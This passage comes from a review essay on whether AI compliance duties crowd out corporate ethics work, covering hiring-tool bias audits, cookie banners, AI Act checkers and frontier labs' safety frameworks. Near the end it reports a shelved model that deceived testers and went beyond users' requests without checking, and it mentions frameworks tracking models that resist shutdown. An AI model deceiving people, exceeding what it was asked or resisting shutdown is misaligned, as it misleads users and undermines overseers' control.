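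Unlike most of the evidence, these accounts describe beyond-compliance work that existed and then lost resources to compliance. However, they come from only three of 26 people, and the interviews took place during layoffs. Several participants lost their jobs before or after speaking to the researchers. Legal duties may have saved the surviving part of the ethics team if executives had already decided to cut it, but the law displaced the earlier work if the team had kept its budget and managers reassigned its members. The interviews do not show which happened.

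Justifying ethics work as a way to improve the product also narrowed it. An engineer at a social media company wanted to improve local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the total to affect the team's main targets. Ethics staff who rely on commercial arguments neglect small groups of users, just as those who rely on legal arguments neglect harms that no law covers. Dropping legal arguments would therefore not necessarily lead a company to discuss ethics.

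Ethics staff gained some of the standing they lacked when company policy made their reviews compulsory. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics reviews at some firms were optional at first, and staff had to ask teams to take part. Once senior managers made the reviews a condition of release, product teams expected them and had to consider possible harms in advance. Product managers still made the final decision, but the ethics team no longer depended on finding a sympathetic manager.

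### Fear of what a lawsuit might reveal

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A company sued over a biased lending model may have to hand over its test results and its employees' messages about them. Critics sometimes argue that this discourages firms from looking for harm, because a firm that never tests its model has no damaging results to disclose.

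The interviews by Wang and colleagues provide some evidence about discovery, but it mainly suggests that firms have a reason to fix their products before outsiders can read their files. A participant at a large entertainment company said that press coverage of AI failures makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could reveal embarrassing facts if it reached discovery. Wang and colleagues present this as a reason why companies invest in RAI.

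The same fear can have either effect, depending on how likely a lawsuit is. Suppose a lender's model is biased, and fixing it would cost $500,000 and remove the risk of a lawsuit. If a customer sues, the lender pays $2 million if it did not know about the bias, or $10 million if its own tests prove that it knew and did nothing. The table shows the lender's expected cost, ignoring the small cost of the test.

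| What the lender does | 10% chance of a lawsuit | 30% chance of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Never tests the model | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Tests it and leaves it biased | $1 million | $3 million |
| Tests it and fixes it | $500,000 | $500,000 |

When lawsuits are rare, the lender's cheapest choice is not to test its model. Once the chance of a lawsuit passes 25%, testing and fixing the model costs less. A law that made testing compulsory would remove the first choice, and the lender would then do best to fix the model however likely a lawsuit was. In that case, a compliance duty would produce ethical work. It would fail if the lender could choose a test too weak to find anything, because the lender could then get a certificate without learning what was wrong with the model.

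Two of the 16 interviewees came close to describing the discouraging effect. The participant who mentioned discovery also said that more regulation could hurt RAI if companies were unsure whether "the act of engaging in the work itself might be creating risk". Another said that their social media company was doing RAI work but was too scared to talk about it publicly or to implement anything that would make it visible. The company feared that journalists might criticise an imperfect effort more harshly than no effort. Neither participant described their company cancelling a test because of what a court might see. The effect is plausible, but these interviews do not establish that it happens, and a firm that had avoided a test for this reason would be unlikely to tell a researcher.

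The same interviews give some support to the framing claim. A participant in manufacturing found it easy to interest colleagues in privacy assessments and bias tests, but said of accountability, transparency and effects on workers, "that gets a little murkier". Managers in the experiment by Cuéllar and colleagues similarly overlooked layoffs. In both cases, the reason could be that the law didn't cover these issues or that they were hard to measure.

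### The same law and different ideas of responsibility

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) found large differences among people working on the same social problem. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems against human trafficking, some from companies and others from law enforcement, research or survivor support. The differences suggest that compliance alone does not explain why people's thinking narrows, since we would then expect people who work under similar rules to stop at similar points. Nearly all the interviewees had a strong moral purpose, so indifference cannot easily explain what they overlooked.

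One participant, who gathered intelligence from the dark web, treated privacy only as a matter of handling data lawfully: "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have." Beyond that, this person would use whatever data helped to expose exploitation. Another participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, thought a system that went from finding general patterns to identifying individuals would carry a completely different category of risk. This participant accepted that the resulting limits would make investigations less effective, but thought protecting human rights justified them.

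The first participant clearly treated the legal minimum as sufficient, at least for privacy, but seems to have done so because finding victims was urgent rather than because of the law. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the second participant noticed more because of an academic background and experience in several professional settings.

They identify four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. People may fail to notice it, decide that something else matters more, lack the power to act on it, or act in a way that has no lasting effect on the product. The framing claim is about the first point, and displacement is mostly about the third. When the interviewer asked one investigator whether using demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, the investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". That person apparently didn't see the question as part of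 the job. But investigators are supposed to detect hidden crimes, and that aim could crowd out a concern about profiling with or without compliance paperwork.

Commercial work on supply chains is more directly relevant to compliance. One participant, who worked on software that rates suppliers as low, medium or high risk, said that most companies did not care about the issue until investors pressured them. Another pointed out that reducing a company's risk does not necessarily reduce a worker's. If a clothing brand learns that a factory may be using forced labour and switches suppliers, for example, the brand's risk falls, but the workers may be no better off. Waldman's privacy professionals described a similar narrowing of focus from customers' risks to the company's.

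Some participants built protections into their products because they had thought about who might get hurt. One team designed a support chatbot for people whose abuser might be watching them use it. It requires no account, has a quick-exit button, and resets after two hours without activity. Another team considered storing photographs of workers to tell apart those with similar names. Front-line staff liked the idea, but the team rejected it because the photographs might endanger the workers.

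A member of the second team said the "luxury of time" at a research institute had made its fieldwork possible. By contrast, a participant on a fellowship had concluded that responsible design required long contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it, but had no money or connections to arrange this and eventually lost motivation. Here too, the people who acted on their concerns had more time and money than those who did not. With only 14 interviewees from such different organisations, the study can show how concerns get lost but not how often this happens in technology firms.

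### Generative AI and the frontier laboratories

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score loan applications. The reviewers recommend that future researchers study the leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, among other subjects. These firms move quickly and their work has high stakes, so findings from a bank or an established software company may not apply to them.

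The 2023 interviews include a few accounts of generative AI at other or unnamed firms. In Wang and colleagues' study, a participant said that the technology had made more people notice ethical issues but had strengthened the drive to innovate even more. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that people inside one company had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a product's release, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. One company added a list of blocked terms before a public demonstration, and the list broke other systems. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and responses, but the product team refused to give up an exciting feature and accepted the cautious advice only for other parts of the system.

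Generative AI also divides responsibility between companies. One firm trains a general-purpose model, and another turns it into a hiring assistant or a chatbot. The developer may never see how real users behave, and the second firm may know little about how the model was built. The developer may also be unable to check for bias because the second firm holds the personal data it needs. Both firms could meet their legal duties without either looking for harm that arises only when the two products work together.

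Deng and colleagues stopped collecting papers in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply. Their review can therefore describe how companies behaved while they expected these duties, but not how the duties then changed their behaviour.

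## Measurements of how firms comply

Staff can describe how a law changed their work, but they often can't tell whether their employer obeys it. Outsiders can sometimes check by reading what a firm must publish or by testing its website. They have done this in most detail for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Critics tend to conflate three ways an employer can fall short. An employer that uses a hiring tool without a required audit breaks the law. One that publishes an audit based on made-up data may comply with the law without serving its purpose. One that stops testing whether the tool is fair to disabled applicants, because the compulsory audit has used up the budget, does less than it used to beyond what the law requires. Only in this third case does compliance displace ethical practice. Outsiders rarely know what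 an employer tested before a law took effect, so they can measure the first two failures much better than the third.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

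The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women and passes 150 men and 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

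New York City's rules require these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but not for age or disability. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 does not require an employer to take any specific action after a poor result, such as a ratio of 0.67, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains this in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish a table like that and keep using the tool without breaking the law's requirements.

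### A search of 391 employers

The law's supporters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer ones. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites without submitting an application. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct errors.

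| Employers | Number searched | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably made publishing audits look more common than it was.

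No audit was found for about 95% of these employers, but Wright and colleagues explain that this does not show that all of them broke the law. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may send its notices by email, which the law allows. It may be using a tool while unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it has chosen to keep private. The audit may also be somewhere on the website where a student could not find it in half an hour.

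Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors such as human judgement. A firm that bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample therefore needs an audit. If it swaps the weights of the score and the interview, it no longer needs one, even though the software and its bias are unchanged. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

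That freedom is partly a loophole, but a firm that gives a biased score less weight also reduces the harm the score can do. One employer told the researchers that it had lawfully avoided the audit by no longer using its tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether New York applicants were better off depends on how biased the human recruiters were, and no law requires anyone to publish that.

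An employer with a poor audit result also has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of maximum daily fines would come to $547,500, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would help the person suing. In a companion study, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues examined were that low.

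The auditors' accounts are second-hand, but together with the ratios they suggest that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. This evidence is more concrete than the worries about lawsuits that responsible-AI staff described in interviews. But those worries seem to deter firms from publishing results more than from testing, since these clients had already paid for audits.

### What the published audits contain

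Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In the audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, a much higher share than nine ratios out of 386. A single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, so many audits can have a low ratio even when low ratios are rare. The later collection was also much larger. A low ratio for a small group may be due to chance, and the four-fifths rule does not determine whether an employer has discriminated.

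The quality of the data is a bigger problem than the ratios. Auditors are supposed to use records of real applicants, but they may use test data if there are too few records, and the city has set no requirements for test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one report, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will show little difference between men and women however the tool treats real people, so such an audit can satisfy the rule without measuring the tool's bias.

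Even when an audit uses real records, the auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from the company that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different companies, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Pfizer and others were reporting the same underlying analyses. Pooling is legal, but one employer may interview half its applicants and another only the top 5%. Two groups can be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of reaching the top 5%.

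Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Missing answers can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Asian, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The Asian applicants' impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all of them were Asian and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 1.2 times the other group's 50%.

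Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some companies nevertheless treated the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Edelman describes how a document comes to be accepted in place of a result, and these cases fit at least the early stages of that account,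 before any judge is involved.

Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law names. These employers seem to have treated the minimum as the target, like the plant managers in Sooy's experiment who set their equipment to exactly 80%. This isn't evidence that they did less than before, because they may never have tested for age or disability bias, or may test for it privately and see no reason to publish the results. Without the law, most of the 116 audits would probably not be public, and some would not have been done.

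### The State Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and has an interest in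 employers taking the law seriously.

The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies, since one company may account for several, and the city has not established that any of them was an actual violation. The city knew about all 32 companies because each had published an audit. The review therefore does not cover employers that published no audit, and it is better evidence about the regulator than about firms in general.

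The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

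A small fine that is unlikely to be enforced resembles the weak penalties that worked less well than no penalty in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments, but no study has measured whether New York employers became less careful about bias after 2023.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that does not look for violations will have little evidence of them.

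Enforcement may now be getting stricter. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) said enforcement of Local Law 144 could tighten if the department acted on the recommendations. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, from the Federal Trade Commission. But the department enforces many laws, so a tougher approach overall may not bring more checks on hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

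Other states have chosen different legal minimums. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, under which an employer violates civil rights if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits. The employer with the ratio of 0.67 would have to worry about that ratio in Illinois but would not have to calculate it in Connecticut. Testing for bias will go beyond what Connecticut law requires, but it may help employers there because courts may take it into account when someone sues for discrimination. Whether employers test seriously or just produce paperwork for court will depend on how closely judges read the tests.

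### Cookie consent under the GDPR

Researchers can measure violations more directly on websites, because a site that asks for consent has to show its request to every visitor. Many sites store cookies, small files that can track people, and consent to nonessential cookies must meet the GDPR's standard. Anyone can see whether a consent banner makes refusing as easy as accepting, and software can record which cookies the site stores after a visitor refuses.

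In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 of the UK's 10,000 most popular websites, each with a consent banner from one of the five leading suppliers. They set three minimum conditions: the visitor must actively consent, refusing everything must be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box may be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Sites that make money from tracking therefore had a commercial reason to leave the button out.

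In a larger study, *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) used software to operate the cookie banners on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4% probably still collected their data after visitors refused. The two studies can't show whether compliance improved between 2020 and 2024, because the earlier one judged the design of the banners and the later one compared visitors' choices with the cookies that sites then used.

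A banner with no way to refuse openly breaks the rules, but a refusal button that has no effect on tracking is worse in one respect, because visitors believe they have protected themselves. It is also a case of decoupling, in which the site displays the procedure but continues tracking as before. Some of these failures may be mistakes, since a small business can install a banner without realising that it must also configure its advertising software. Whether deliberate or not, the usual problem on these sites was a failure to meet the legal minimum, so critics who say that firms do no more than comply are overestimating many of them, at least for cookies.

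### Compliance checkers for the AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and researchers have begun by testing the tools that firms use to learn their duties under it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, chosen from 45 inspected in September 2025. One drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Eight of the 12 were online questionnaires. The researchers completed these for six AI systems, including a CV screener and an email spam filter, and collected 48 reports.

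Most of the 12 tools reduce the law to classifying a system as prohibited, high-risk or neither. Ten cover the prohibited practices and the definition of a high-risk system, but only four or five cover any given duty that applies to high-risk systems, such as managing risks, checking data quality, arranging human oversight or testing accuracy. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's own, covers any of these duties.

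A small company with a CV-screening product could thus learn in ten minutes that the product is high-risk without being asked whether its training data include enough women. Tao and colleagues point out that a classification tool is only meant to get that far, and that a few multiple-choice questions cannot establish whether a company manages its data well. Classification is also a sensible first step while the high-risk duties are a year away. But they see a danger that users will mistake this step for the whole assessment and gain a false sense of compliance.

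The reports give users limited help with the next step. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is appropriate because the tool does not know all the facts, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would resolve the uncertainty. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 contained no practical instruction. Most of those 168 stated a legal duty without explaining how to meet it.

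The tools also made mistakes. One treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. A company that believed this result might abandon a lawful product. Another tool, a customised version of ChatGPT, gave opposite answers about the same system depending on the underlying model.

One conversational checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The user was right, but a company could object to a correct answer in the same way, or reword its description until it got a more favorable result. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues tested the tools rather than the companies that rely on them, so it remains unknown how many firms have sought a more favorable result, or stopped asking questions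 once they had one.

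## Company records: ethics offices, safety commitments and decisions beyond the law

Outsiders can test a website or read an audit, but they can't measure a company's decision not to launch a product. Evidence of such decisions comes from company announcements, leaks, press reports and staff who leave. An ethical commitment has force if it changes what a firm does when keeping it is expensive, and only some of the commitments in the best-documented cases since 2019 did so. The most recent cases involve frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two of them held back models in 2026, as laws on safety disclosure were coming into effect.

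### When an ethics office has power

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) ask how an outsider could tell a working ethics office from one that exists for show. They judge companies by behaviour rather than intentions, because outsiders can observe only behaviour. They argue that an office is more than a symbol if and only if it has power, meaning it can get other parts of the company to do what they would not otherwise do.

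They take their account of power from a theory that organisation researchers published in 1971. A department has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

- it helps the company to cope with uncertainty, such as how regulators or customers will react to a product;
- nobody else could easily do its work;
- its work is central, so that other departments depend on it and the main business would soon suffer if it stopped.

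An ethics panel whose advice engineers may ignore fails the last condition of the test for power, however wise its members are. A legal department that must approve every launch passes, so power alone can't show that an office cares about ethics. Biddle and colleagues therefore also ask whether the office sets specific requirements for other departments and justifies them by the values the company advertises.

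A journalist could put most of their questions to a company, such as which projects need the ethics office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, who can dismiss its members, and whether former staff may criticise the company freely. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office should answer in good faith, and that silence is evidence against the company, though not proof.

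The test is lenient, because an office that changes one project in a hundred has some power and so is not symbolic. Biddle and colleagues accept that a company with such an office may still be ethics washing if the office is too small for the company, enforces its principles only when convenient, or helps to hide misconduct. They also grant that a powerless office could do some good, for instance if its posters prompt a researcher to think about who might get hurt.

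In their account, an ethics office can gain power from public or market pressure, from government, or from people the company can't easily replace, such as big investors and engineers with scarce skills. This counts against the claim that law displaces ethics, because a new AI law gives the office a risk to manage and gives product teams a reason to need it. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had also noticed this effect, though they had little power over harms that no law covered.

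### Google's council and Microsoft's team

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 to advise on hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members, who included Floridi, were unpaid and were to meet four times a year. Google's developers could ignore their recommendations. Many employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, and critics outside the company attacked the membership too. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

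The council had almost no power by Biddle and colleagues' criteria, because Google could lose it without disrupting any product. This judgement is partly a prediction, since the council never had a chance to advise on anything. The employees who objected had more influence than the experts. A year earlier, staff protests had also led Google not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. These workers were hard to replace, which Biddle and colleagues list as a source of power, and they could use that power without an ethics office.

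Microsoft's dismissal of its ethics and society team in 2023 is harder to judge. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Communications of the ACM's *Computing and Social Responsibility* says the whole team was cut in a round of layoffs at about the time Microsoft launched Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who broke the story for the newsletter Platformer, reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and only seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. They also reported that an executive had told the team of heavy pressure from top management to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast.

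Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff for six years, in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and remained after the cuts. Two months later its president, Brad Smith, said the total was nearly 350 people, 129 of them full-time.

Both accounts can be true. Microsoft launched Copilot without the team, so the team was not central in Biddle and colleagues' sense, though it may have helped with individual designs. Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules and dismissed people who helped designers think about them. This resembles the displacement that critics describe, with company policy in the place of law. Kit Colbert, VMware's chief technology officer, told Communications of the ACM that policies that start outside research and development are often hard to bring into it, which is a reason to worry about such a choice.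 But outsiders don't know how much of the team's work the remaining staff took over.

Neither case shows law displacing ethics. In 2019 there was no AI law for Google to comply with, and in March 2023 the EU AI Act was still a draft. The reported pressure at Microsoft came from competition. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a study of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, proposes more generally that when companies race to release products, ethics reviewers may keep their titles and meetings but lose the time and authority to change anything. The study relies on public documents and press reports, so it can suggest that this happens but not measure how often.

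In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. No law required the promise or penalised the company for breaking it.

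### Disclosure becomes law

Since 2025, some promises of this kind have acquired legal backing. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

| Rule | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
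| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | For signatories with the most powerful models: keep a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and report serious incidents | Published July 2025; the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |

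The EU code is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties, and a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show this some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break those duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

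None of the three sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. They mostly require a company to write down its own standard and follow it. This makes voluntary promises more credible but gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has pledged not to release any model that deceives testers in more than 2% of trials, and its new model does so in 3%. Releasing it would now break Californian law. If the company had pledged only to "consider deception carefully before release", it could release the model legally. A cautious lawyer would prefer the second wording, leaving the public without a promise that anyone could check.

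### Changes in the companies' frameworks

Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Later revisions changed the frameworks in different directions.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision loosened some commitments. The company stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, saying other policies would deal with it. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. It kept its requirement for safeguards during development as well as at release for models in the most dangerous category, "Critical".

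In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it had promised to avoid, including weapons. In September, however, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, expanded its safety framework to cover models that manipulate people on a large scale and models that might resist attempts to shut them down. The manipulation risk is similar to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

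Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did, and instead committed the company to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

Anthropic revised its policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits the suspicion that companies promise less once a broken promise can cost them money. Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. The public record does not show which explanation is correct. Competition explains OpenAI's escape clause better than the law does, because OpenAI wrote it before California's legislature had passed SB 53. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework but requires it to publish the change and justify it within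 30 days.

These frameworks and laws also cover only part of what critics mean by ethics. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers dependent would not qualify. OpenAI's language had narrowed in the same way well before the law. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* counted 687 uses of "safe" and related words in the company's 2024 web articles, and seven of "ethics". Of 424 articles published from 2015 to mid-2025, 16 used any form of the word "ethics". The one that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title had contained the word. These counts can't show how OpenAI makes decisions, but they make it unlikely that SB 53 caused the narrowing.

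### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. A July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable systems. There was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company paused some training and evaluation, and it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

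On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in this category, and the rating required stronger safeguards.

Four weeks later, the company cancelled the October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), her reasons were that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with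 them.

This looks like a safety review with the power that Google's council lacked. Staff raised a concern, and the company gave up a product it had announced as state of the art in several fields. But the public record doesn't show who made the final decision, or whether the safety staff could have blocked the release over executives' objections. The model's faults were also commercial, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or does things they never asked for. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could succeed when a change would also improve the product, so a model that customers loved but that harmed other people would be a harder test.

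OpenAI did not give up the product for long, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

No law sets a maximum level of deception for an AI model, and Jain cited the company's own standard. But the law was still relevant. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the EU code, which OpenAI signed, allows a developer to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set itself. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have been unlawful if the model fell short of OpenAI's published framework, though OpenAI has not said that it did. Even then, California's maximum fine would have been trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might have been serious.

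If OpenAI's written policy ruled out the release, the decision counts as compliance with company policy, even though it went beyond the legal minimum. The critics object to companies whose policies require no more than the law does. OpenAI's policy evidently required more, and the company's legal obligations did not stop it from applying that policy.

Politics may have mattered as well. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The government had already put pressure on the company without using a statute. In June, the administration asked it to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI may have held back its next model partly to avoid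 another such request.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a set of steps that he called voluntary and unilateral (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

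According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard for the next generation "than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident prompted this. The company raised its standard, found that it did not meet it, and waited. This is closer to beyond-compliance practice than OpenAI's decision, which applied an existing standard. Anthropic took this step even though in February it had stopped promising steps of this kind.

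Anthropic also announced that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

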